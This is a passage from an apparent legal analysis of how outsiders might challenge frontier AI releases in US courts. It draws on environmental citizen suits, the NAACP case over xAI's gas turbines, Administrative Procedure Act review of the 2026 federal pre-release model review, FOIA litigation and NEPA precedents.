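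The entries on the public report are the least certain. Scalia dissented in *Akins* because the whole public lacked the information the voters sought, while Kennedy joined the majority.

None of these views would make a broad statute void. A federal court would turn away the uninjured plaintiffs, but the hospital could still sue under the same clause. Congress would therefore lose little by writing "any person", but it could help plaintiffs by also stating whom the report protects and how a missing report harms those people.

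Metcalf and colleagues propose that the law go further by making developers answer to a regulator for their impact assessments and the regulator answer to the public, with recourse to the courts when an assessment is inadequate. Under *Summers*, a statute cannot let people sue in federal court merely as members of the public, but Congress could write a narrower clause for people with something at stake.

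In his *Summers* dissent, Justice Breyer imagined a law that let environmental groups sue if their members had used the affected land and commented on earlier timber sales, and were likely to do both again. He thought the majority could not call such a law unconstitutional. A similar law for AI could let associations sue if their members run systems that depend on a developer's models and have commented on its earlier risk reports. An association of hospitals could qualify, although after *Summers* the association would be wise to name a member hospital that the next release threatens.

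## Citizen suits under environmental statutes

In 1970, Congress allowed "any person" to sue polluters under the Clean Air Act. It added similar citizen-suit provisions to the Clean Water Act two years later and then to most of the other major environmental statutes. These provisions give outsiders a cause of action, which California and New York left out of their AI statutes. None of the environmental statutes regulates AI models, but plaintiffs have half a century of experience with citizen suits, and one group is already using the Clean Air Act against an AI company's power plant.

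### From the violation to the judgment

A citizen suit is normally based on a violation. Under the Clean Air Act (text in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*), a private plaintiff can sue a company that is violating an emission limit, a permit condition or a government order. Because many of these limits are numerical and permits often require companies to monitor and report their own pollution, a plaintiff can sometimes prove a violation from the defendant's records.

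Citizens can usually sue only over a current violation. In *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), a meatpacking company in Virginia had repeatedly discharged more pollution into a river than its permit allowed. Two environmental groups sued in June 1984, a few weeks after the company's last reported violation. The Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act, which allows suits against anyone "alleged to be in violation", does not let citizens sue over violations that are wholly in the past. They must allege in good faith that the violations are continuous or intermittent. Congress relaxed this rule for the Clean Air Act in 1990, so citizens can now sue over past violations if there is evidence that the company repeated them.

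The plaintiff must usually notify the company, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and then wait 60 days before suing. The wait gives the company time to comply and the government time to act. Under a similar rule for AI, a nonprofit that learned of a model 60 days before its release would have no time left to sue before the release.

If the EPA or the state has already sued over the violation and is "diligently prosecuting" the case, citizens cannot bring their own suit, though they can join the government's case if it is in federal court. Judges tend to be generous to the government about what counts as diligent. The Tenth Circuit held in *Karr v. Hefner* (2007) that the government's efforts need not be "far-reaching or zealous", so a mild government settlement can block a more ambitious private suit.

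The statutes let "any person" sue, but under *Lujan* a plaintiff in federal court must still show an injury. A plaintiff who wins can get an injunction and make the company pay civil penalties. Under the Clean Air Act, the penalties go to the US Treasury, except that the judge may direct up to $100,000 to projects that benefit public health or the environment. The plaintiff gets no damages, but the Supreme Court held in *Laidlaw*, the case about mercury in a river, that penalties can help plaintiffs by deterring further violations. The judge can order one side to pay the other's costs, including lawyers' and expert witnesses' fees. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, so without fee awards few groups could afford a long case that brings them no money. If the parties settle, the Justice Department and the EPA have 45 days to comment before the judge can approve the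 deal.

One group, Tennessee Riverkeeper, has filed 31 citizen suits under the Clean Water Act since 2010, or about two a year, according to *Waiting 26 years ‘for this shoe to drop’* (Phillis, 2026). Citizen suits have also cost oil and gas companies millions of dollars and secured the removal of lead pipes in Flint, Michigan. These well-known successes do not show how often plaintiffs win, and national figures on outcomes are scarce.

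### Suing over a danger before anyone breaks a rule

The Clean Air Act also lets citizens sue anyone who "proposes to construct" a major source of pollution without the required permit. The 60-day wait does not apply to these suits, so a neighbour can go to court before construction starts. This is the closest the Act comes to allowing an advance challenge. It works because Congress made the permit a condition of construction, so the judge has to decide only whether the plant needs a permit and has one, whereas a developer needs no such permit to release a frontier model.

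The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the federal waste statute, lets citizens sue anyone who has contributed to the handling or disposal of waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment, even if they broke no rule. Citizens normally have to give 90 days' notice. The Clean Air Act gives a similar power to act against an endangerment only to the EPA.

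The danger must still exist when the plaintiff sues. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), KFC Western had removed oil-contaminated soil from its land and later sued the previous owners for the cost. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the danger had passed. It added that a threat can be imminent even if its effects come later, as long as the threat itself is present now.

The First Circuit applied this rule generously in *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006), a case about mercury from a chemical plant on the Penobscot River. It held that the plaintiffs had to show only a reasonable prospect of serious, near-term harm, not that the mercury had already hurt anyone. The court also upheld an order requiring a former owner of the plant to pay for an independent scientific study of the river.

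That remedy would suit AI well, because a plaintiff who could show a reasonable prospect of serious harm might ask for an independent evaluation of a model before asking a judge to stop its release. RCRA cannot be used this way because a model is not waste. Judges would have a harder task under a similar law for AI, since scientists can measure the mercury in a river and compare it with levels known to be toxic, but they have no comparable scale for the danger of a model's capabilities.

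### The fluoride case

Under section 21 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), anyone can petition the EPA for a rule on a chemical, and the agency has 90 days to respond. If it refuses or does nothing, the petitioner has 60 days to sue. If the petition sought a new rule, the judge holds a fresh hearing, where the petitioner must prove that the chemical more likely than not presents an unreasonable risk. A judge reviewing an agency's decision usually asks only whether the agency acted reasonably on the evidence it had. If the petitioner succeeds, the judge orders the EPA to start regulating but does not write the rule.

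Food & Water Watch and other groups used section 21 to challenge the fluoride that many American towns add to drinking water to prevent tooth decay. In 2016 they petitioned the EPA to ban the practice, arguing that fluoride could harm children's developing brains. The EPA refused, and the groups sued in federal court in San Francisco. Environmental Law Reporter's *Food and Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) records that Judge Edward Chen held two trials. After the second, in September 2024, he found that fluoride presented an unreasonable risk at 0.7 milligrams per litre, the level recommended in the United States.

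Judge Chen relied on a safety margin, without finding it certain that fluoridated water lowers children's IQ. By default, the EPA wants the harmful level of a chemical to be at least ten times the level people are exposed to, and he found that the margin for fluoride was too small. His reasoning shows how a court can act on uncertain evidence of harm when the regulator already has a method for handling the uncertainty.

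The EPA appealed. According to Mondaq's *Trump EPA seeks reversal of ruling that typical levels of drinking water*, it argued that the only relevant witness on standing had naturally fluoridated water, so an order about added fluoride would not remedy the injury. The Ninth Circuit (2026) set the ruling aside on 21 May for a different reason. After the first trial, Judge Chen had put the case on hold so that newer research could be considered. The appeals court held that he had violated the principle that judges decide the case the parties present, without improving it for them.

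The case therefore returns to Judge Chen, who must decide it on the evidence as it stood in August 2020. According to E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA*, that evidence excludes the final version of a federal review of fluoride research that had provided much of the support for his earlier decision. The appeals court did not rule on the science or on the legal questions about citizen petitions. In August 2026 the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court for more time to seek review.

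Ten years after the petition, the groups still have no rule. The chemical has not changed in that time, but an AI developer would have replaced the disputed model many times. A limit on new evidence would also be a bigger problem in an AI case. A judge limited to evidence available in August 2020 could not consider ChatGPT, which OpenAI released more than two years later.

### xAI's gas turbines

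xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, is now part of SpaceX. It has used gas turbines to power its Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, and the first dispute concerned turbines that it ran without permits in Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood of the city. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sent notice of a suit in June 2025. In July, before the 60 days were over, the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines. xAI had applied for that permit months earlier, so the notice may have made little difference.

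The second dispute concerns a larger plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, that supplies Colossus 2. According to the NAACP's complaint, xAI and a subsidiary installed 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without an air permit. The NAACP gave notice on 13 February 2026 and sued 60 days later, on 14 April. It alleges that the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. The threshold for the type of permit at issue is 250 tons a year.

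The NAACP wants the court to shut the turbines down until xAI has permits and to make the company install the best available pollution controls. It is also asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. At that rate, a single violation lasting a year would cost about $45 million, which SpaceX can probably afford. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that SpaceX's stock market flotation in June was the largest in history.

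The complaint includes evidence about individual people, which Hunt's case against OpenAI lacked. One NAACP member, a nurse, rents a home less than a mile from the turbines and wears earplugs at night because of the noise. A couple about five and a half miles away use their gazebo and invite relatives over less often because they fear the pollution.

xAI had reason to think that it did not need permits. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines were exempt because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that Judge Debra Brown disagreed on 30 October 2026. She held that the regulator's opinion did not bind the court and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under the federal rules that Mississippi had adopted. She also held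 that the NAACP had a right to sue under the statute, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*. xAI had argued that the group could not sue for its members.

The ruling came 199 days after the NAACP sued, and it only allowed the case to continue. The NAACP had asked for a preliminary injunction on 6 May, and the court scheduled a hearing for 24 August, but no decision on the request had been reported by early November. Meanwhile, the plant had grown by June to more than twice its original 27 turbines, according to Vladeck.

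Even a complete victory for the NAACP would not change how Grok behaves. The case concerns a data centre's emissions, so xAI could get its permits, install the controls and release the same model. An order to switch off the turbines might slow training for a while, but the judge would have no reason to consider whether Grok is safe. A nonprofit worried about Grok's capabilities could bring this kind of suit only if it had members who were exposed to the emissions.

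### Whether the president can stop a citizen suit

On 15 June 2026 the US government asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (Department of Justice, 2026) argued that cutting the plant's power would endanger national security. It described Grok as one of only three leading AI models suitable for critical operations on the military's secret and top-secret networks.

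The Clean Air Act gives the government the right to join any citizen suit, and the department argued that this includes a right to end it. It also argued that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president the executive power, lets the president decide not to enforce a law in a particular case. Fines paid to the Treasury punish a wrong against the public and do not compensate the plaintiff, so in the department's view a private group that seeks them over the government's objection takes over the president's job. Without a right to dismiss, the department reasoned, the government could block a citizen suit only by prosecuting the company itself, so it could never choose to leave the company alone.

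xAI went further and argued that the citizen suit provision is unconstitutional. On its theory, as Route Fifty describes it, only the executive branch can enforce federal law. The Justice Department's position is narrower, because it accepts that Congress may let injured people sue for remedies of their own, such as lost wages in a discrimination case.

The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes* replies that no court has adopted the department's central argument and that the federal government used to take a different position. It also criticises the department for barely explaining how its reading fits with the rule that blocks a citizen suit when the government is diligently prosecuting the violation. This objection is good because Congress would hardly have needed that rule if the government could end any citizen suit at will.

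Companies are making a similar argument against qui tam suits, in which a private person sues over fraud against the government and keeps part of the money recovered. The False Claims Act expressly lets the government dismiss these suits. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the government can dismiss a suit even if it joins the case late. Justice Thomas dissented and questioned whether qui tam suits are constitutional. Two other justices wanted the Court to consider that question in a suitable case. A federal trial judge in Florida then held in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* (2024) that these suits violate Article II, and the losing side appealed.

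Both sides in the xAI case compare Clean Air Act citizen suits with qui tam suits under the False Claims Act. The Justice Department argues that qui tam suits have a history going back to the country's founding, which Clean Air Act suits lack. The NAACP points out that Congress wrote a power of dismissal into the False Claims Act but not into the Clean Air Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ motion raises questions about Clean Air Act citizen suits*.

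Judge Brown sided with the NAACP on both the statute and the Constitution. On 19 October she let the government join the case but not dismiss it. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the Act that would allow dismissal, as quoted in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement by one of the organisations representing the NAACP. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's constitutional argument, reasoning that citizen plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves, so "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power".

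The government appealed in September, before Judge Brown ruled, but the Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit.

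The next appeal would also go to the Fifth Circuit, where the government has a better chance. In a 2024 pollution case against ExxonMobil, eight of that court's judges warned that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role. Seven others saw no constitutional problem, partly because the government supported that suit, whereas it opposes this one.

Phillis counted four pending challenges to citizen suits in August 2026. In one, the Pacific Legal Foundation, a right-leaning legal group, represents Springfield, Tennessee, which Tennessee Riverkeeper has sued over sewage. David Adelman, a law professor, told Phillis that he would once have given such challenges almost no chance, but that with the current Supreme Court it is "not implausible" that one could succeed.

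The foundation's main practical argument is that voters can hold the government accountable for its enforcement decisions but cannot do the same to a private group. That concern is reasonable when a group sues repeatedly. It is less persuasive in the xAI case because Congress, which voters also elect, required the permits and let citizens enforce the requirement. The government is also an important customer of the company it wants to protect, and Congress anticipated conflicts of this kind. It authorised citizen suits partly because the government is sometimes the polluter, according to Richard Lazarus, a Harvard law professor quoted by Phillis.

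If the challengers win, how much the ruling weakens a future AI statute would depend on the remedy the statute offers. Most of the Article II argument concerns fines paid to the Treasury, and the foundation's lawyer does not object to suits that compensate the plaintiff or to many procedural challenges. An AI law that let injured people seek only an injunction would be easier to defend, although xAI's broader theory might threaten such a law too.

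### What carries over to AI

A notice period would be useful for AI because a developer that had forgotten to publish a risk report could fix the problem before anyone paid for a lawsuit. The period would have to be much shorter than 60 days, or not apply when a release is near, just as it doesn't apply to suits over unpermitted construction. Fee awards might matter even more than they do in pollution cases, since a challenger would need expensive specialists to test a model or examine the developer's own tests. A private right to sue would also let outsiders enforce the law when an attorney general loses interest or the federal government depends on the developer's product.

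AI law has no equivalent of the 250-ton threshold. Judge Brown can decide whether a plant needs a permit without deciding how dangerous smog is, because Congress and the EPA have already dealt with that. If California's legislature simply added a citizen suit to SB 53, outsiders could enforce the deadline for a report. But the only limits on a model's dangerous capabilities would be whatever limits the developer had set in its own safety framework, and those might be too loose for anyone to prove a violation.

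## Challenging the government decision behind a deployment

The NAACP's case against xAI depends on a rule that certain power plants need a permit. When a project needs official permission, an outsider can also sue the agency that grants it, which is often easier than suing the company. No US law requires a licence to release a frontier model. But in the summer of 2026 the executive branch began reviewing models before release, so there may now be a government decision to challenge.

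### What the Administrative Procedure Act offers

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets people "adversely affected or aggrieved" by an agency's decision ask a federal court to review it. This gives outsiders a cause of action, which they usually lack against a developer. They still need standing, and the statute behind the decision must arguably protect their interest, but the Supreme Court has called this second test "not especially demanding".

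Besides checking an agency's powers and procedures, a judge can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means badly reasoned. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it expected drivers to detach the belts. The Supreme Court held this unlawful because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. The challengers did not have to prove how many lives airbags would save. A judge could reject an agency's approval of an AI model on similar grounds if the agency ignored an alarming test result in its own file.

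The judge normally works from the administrative record, the documents officials had before them when they decided. For an AI model, the record might include the developer's safety tests, which a private plaintiff could otherwise spend months trying to obtain. But challengers can rarely add evidence later, so a nonprofit that has found a serious flaw in a model must send its findings to the agency before the decision.

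If the law bans a product that lacks approval, a court can take the product off the market by setting aside its approval. In April 2023 a federal judge in Texas suspended the approval of mifepristone, which had been on sale for more than 20 years. The Supreme Court put the order on hold two weeks later, and the case eventually failed for lack of standing.

### Licences and hearings

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest that a government approval process for AI could borrow from those for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. They conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law first, and worry that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. But the procedures that slow a regulator down, such as publishing a proposal and answering objections, also let outsiders take part.

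Nuclear licensing gives outsiders an unusually formal role. If a licence may affect someone's interests, that person can ask for a hearing, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must hold one. To join as a party, the person must show a personal stake and raise at least one specific dispute with the application, backed by facts or expert opinion.

In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court decided whether opponents who had not become parties to a licensing proceeding could challenge the licence in court. The commission had licensed a company to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas for 40 years. Texas had submitted critical comments. Fasken Land and Minerals, a local landowner and oil business, had tried to join the proceeding, but the commission refused to admit it. Both challenged the licence in the Fifth Circuit, which cancelled it.

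The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three, without deciding whether the licence was lawful. The governing statute lets only a "party aggrieved" challenge a licence, and commenting had not made Texas a party. Fasken could challenge its exclusion from the hearing, and had already done so unsuccessfully in another court, but it could not challenge the licence itself. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented because he thought Texas and Fasken had both participated enough to qualify as parties.

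If Congress copied the nuclear statute for AI, only a "party" to the licensing proceeding could sue, and a nonprofit that only sent a letter of objection would not qualify. To become a party, the nonprofit would need a qualified expert and a specific complaint, for example that the developer had tested the model with its web access switched off, and it would have to file before the deadline. The APA lets a "person" harmed by the decision seek review. The choice between "party" and "person" in an AI licensing law would therefore greatly affect outsiders' ability to sue.

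### Petitions and complaints

The APA also lets any interested person petition an agency to issue, change or repeal a rule. The agency must answer within a reasonable time and briefly explain any refusal. A court can review the refusal, and although the Supreme Court has described this review as "extremely limited", the petitioners in *Massachusetts v. EPA* won. They filed in 1999, the agency refused in 2003, and the Court ruled in 2007. A judge can order an agency to answer a petition it has ignored but usually can't tell it what to decide.

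A petition must also go to an agency with power over the subject. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can write rules against unfair or deceptive practices. It could perhaps require developers to have evidence for their safety claims, but it probably couldn't license models without a new statute.

An outsider can also ask the FTC to act against one company. The commission's powers suit an advance challenge fairly well because it can seek an injunction against a company that is "about to violate" the law, and a practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, asked the FTC to stop further commercial releases of OpenAI's GPT-4. The press reported in July that the commission was investigating OpenAI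 over data security and false statements about people, but it did not stop any release.

The nonprofit could not have sued to make the FTC do more. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for that purpose, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce, because an agency has to choose how to spend its limited resources. Courts can review a refusal if Congress has told the agency when it must act. The Court left open whether they could also do so if an agency abandoned its responsibilities altogether.

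A refusal to write a rule is therefore easier to challenge than a refusal to enforce one. But a petition would take so long that many generations of models would come and go before it was resolved. The FRONTIER Act would do little to change this because its emergency power to suspend a model would be optional. A court would probably treat a refusal to use that power like the refusal in *Heckler v. Chaney*.

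### The review of frontier models in 2026

President Trump set up the current federal review on 2 June 2026 through the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", a term the order does not define. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

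The order describes this framework as voluntary and states that it is not intended to authorise mandatory licensing. A standard clause also states that the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity", so an outsider cannot sue just because officials depart from the order.

The White House completed its framework for testing AI models around the start of August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that were missing, including which models the framework covers.

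Most of what is known about the framework comes from leaks. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) collects press accounts by journalists who spoke to people briefed on White House meetings. The framework reportedly applies to closed models with advanced capabilities that could endanger national security, and excludes open models. During the 30 days, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs access to it and restricts its own employees' use. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. If these accounts are right, the framework does not cover the publication of a model's weights, which is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

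Events in June cast doubt on how voluntary the review is. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models worldwide. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without prior public comment. The Harvard Law Review confirms that Anthropic's order was a letter of this kind. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

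Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic, and that the steps together amount to licensing. OpenAI plausibly did notice, but its cooperation doesn't show that the government would have punished a refusal. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman 2026) points out that the government can also apply pressure as a customer, by using federal procurement to impose requirements that the order itself disclaims.

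### Whether anyone can challenge a voluntary review

Under the APA, a court can review only final agency action. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court held that an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The president's order falls outside the APA because the Court does not treat the president as an agency. Decisions by the agencies that run the review could count as final action, but a truly voluntary review has no obvious legal consequences, since a developer that ignored it and released its model would break no law.

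Courts sometimes review a document that an agency calls guidance if officials treat it as binding, as the D.C. Circuit did with an air pollution document in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000). A developer that received an export control letter the day after refusing a review would have a good argument that the review was mandatory in practice. It could also argue that the government had no power to require the review. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that a mandatory permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute would quickly fail in court.

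That argument does little for an outsider who wants to delay a release. Suppose the government clears a model after 30 days, and a nonprofit persuades a judge to set the clearance aside as careless. The developer releases the model anyway, because it never needed the clearance. If the nonprofit instead challenged the whole framework and won, it would remove the only federal check on the release. A court might therefore dismiss either suit because winning it would not redress the nonprofit's injury.

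Legion LegalTech, the outsider that did sue in June, wanted its access to a model restored. The California company makes software for lawyers. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the Commerce Department's order, describing its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It had a contract and had lost its product, so it should have had little trouble establishing standing.

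Its legal claim was harder because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the APA, including the part on judicial review. Legion therefore had to rely on other arguments. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports one of them, that the order went beyond the act altogether. This argument has some basis, since Rozenshtein thinks it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. But in *NRC v. Texas* the Supreme Court compared claims that an agency has wholly exceeded its powers to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which probably left the judge with nothing to decide.

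Lifting the controls was also a government decision, and it put two models back on the market. A nonprofit that thought the models were still dangerous would have faced the same exemption and had more trouble than Legion showing an injury. The Center for American Progress's reform proposal may not help such a group either. It calls on Congress to guarantee access to the courts when an administration restricts a model, but does not ask for the same guarantee when an administration clears one.

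### Protect Democracy's suit for the rules

An outsider who cannot challenge the review can still try to find out what it involves. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them, without proving any further injury. On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the review. It sued the agencies on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify", and that each new model passes through the review before the public can examine the rules.

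A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In September, Protect Democracy agreed with the government to narrow its request. The government then declined to hand over the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

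The refusal came on 30 October, 84 days after the request, so even this suit would have been too slow for a nonprofit with 60 days. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying list of 30 records, totalling 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI companies, sent between June and September, that name partners cleared for early access to a model. The last is a draft of the president's order, which the government identified as its record of the legal authority for the review. The draft is weak support for that authority, since the final order names no statute that authorises the framework.

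The government relies on several FOIA exemptions, including those for national security, internal deliberation and confidential business information. Its national security claim may be weak because that exemption covers only properly classified records, and the complaint cites a White House official's remark in August that the government was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone merely because they were unclassified. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, but only under stricter rules that involve an agency's senior leadership. The exemption for internal deliberation normally protects drafts and advice, not adopted policies, and officials have reportedly shared this policy with AI companies. The emails are harder to obtain because the government links them to confidential customer lists. By early November there was no report of a ruling on any of these exemptions.

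A win would give Protect Democracy a document and would not delay a release. But the document might contain evidence that the government punishes companies for refusing the review. A plaintiff would need that evidence to argue that the review is final agency action.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act, an open-government law, offers another possible route. It generally requires balanced membership and open records when officials set up a group that includes company representatives to give them collective advice. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* criticized a planned working group on AI oversight for reportedly including only government and industry. The government could avoid the act by consulting companies one at a time.

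### When NEPA applies

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has let outsiders challenge new technologies before anyone used them widely. It requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before taking "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". NEPA contains no right to sue, so plaintiffs sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Their interest must also be environmental, so someone who fears only for her job cannot use the statute.

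A private project can come under NEPA if it needs a federal permit or depends heavily on federal money. In 2023 Congress narrowed the definition of a major federal action to one under "substantial Federal control and responsibility" and excluded projects with minimal federal funding or involvement. It also said that agencies need not study the environmental effects of anything that is not a final agency action under the APA. The last change matters for AI because a voluntary review that a court cannot examine under the APA probably needs no environmental study either.

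### Reactors, bacteria and plutonium

In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission was spending heavily to develop the breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The commission accepted that it had to study individual test plants, but argued that it did not have to study the programme as a whole because the effects of a future industry were too speculative. In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), the D.C. Circuit disagreed. It held that agencies must make reasonable forecasts and may not dismiss all discussion of the future as a "crystal ball inquiry".

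The court suggested four questions for deciding when a technology programme needs a statement:

- How likely is the technology to become commercially viable, and how soon?
- How much can anyone usefully say now about its effects and the alternatives?
- Is the programme closing off other options as it goes on?
- How severe will the effects be if the technology succeeds?

These questions would suit frontier AI well. In 1973 the court required an environmental impact statement for the whole programme but did not stop the research. *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976) limited that ruling when the Supreme Court held that an agency must prepare a statement only once it has an actual proposal. Congress ended funding for the main demonstration reactor in 1983, largely because of its cost.

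The first planned outdoor release of genetically engineered bacteria led to a more direct challenge. Scientists at the University of California wanted to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved the experiment in 1983. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued, and a judge stopped the experiment in 1984.

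In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld that part of the order. The NIH had barely considered whether the bacteria might spread beyond the field, so the court required a proper environmental assessment, the shorter study an agency uses to decide whether it needs a full statement. But the court lifted a wider ban on approving other such experiments. The scientists sprayed their potatoes in April 1987, almost four years after the approval, and the bacteria did not spread as feared.

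This case is the best precedent for challenging a new technology in advance, because the plaintiffs delayed a release without proving that it would cause harm. They could do so because the university took federal research money and so needed the agency's approval. A company without such funding could legally ignore the NIH's rules, just as an AI developer can ignore the 2026 framework.

Plaintiffs fared worse when an agency had studied the risks carefully. NASA used plutonium to power spacecraft that would travel too far from the Sun to use solar panels, and opponents feared that an accident would scatter it. Federal judges refused to stop the launches of Galileo in 1989, Ulysses in 1990 and Cassini in 1997. NASA had prepared an impact statement for each mission. Cassini carried about 33 kilograms of plutonium dioxide, and NASA estimated that the chance of an accidental re-entry when it later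 flew past Earth was less than one in a million. The opponents disputed NASA's figures, but judges rarely replace an agency's estimate with their own.

NEPA would not have helped the challengers much even if the risk had been larger. The Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that the statute forbids "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so an agency that honestly describes a serious danger may still go ahead.

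### Seven County and the repeal of the common rules

The Supreme Court made NEPA cases harder to win in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after preparing an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit overturned the approval because the board had not said enough about the extra oil drilling the railway would encourage and the resulting refining on the Gulf Coast.

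All eight justices who took part sided with the railway. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". Courts must give agencies substantial deference on what to study and in how much detail, and an agency need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. A flawed statement does not necessarily justify cancelling an approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently. Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two others agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board had no power to refuse the railway over what others did with the oil.

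The ruling weakens the 1973 breeder reactor case without overruling it. The court in that case insisted that an agency look ahead to a whole industry, but an agency can now more easily limit its review to the project in front of it.

The government also removed the common rules for complying with NEPA. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, had issued regulations for all agencies since 1978. It repealed them effective April 2025, after President Trump told it to propose their repeal and a D.C. Circuit panel had doubted its power to make binding rules. Each agency now follows its own procedures.

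One provision that is no longer in force would have helped plaintiffs in an AI case. Since 1986, it had required agencies with incomplete information to consider catastrophic consequences "even if their probability of occurrence is low", as long as credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. Plaintiffs can still argue that ignoring a credible catastrophe is arbitrary, but they must now find a similar duty in the agency's own procedures or persuade a judge without one.

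### Could a licence, contract or test of a model trigger NEPA?

A claim under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has to involve the physical environment. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, residents argued that the regulator should study how restarting the plant's undamaged reactor would affect their mental health. The Supreme Court held in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983) that NEPA covers only effects with a reasonably close causal link to a change in the physical environment. The fear of an accident did not qualify. Anxiety about AI would not qualify either, nor would job losses or political manipulation on their own. Sewage released into a river by a cyberattack would be an environmental effect, as would an engineered crop disease.

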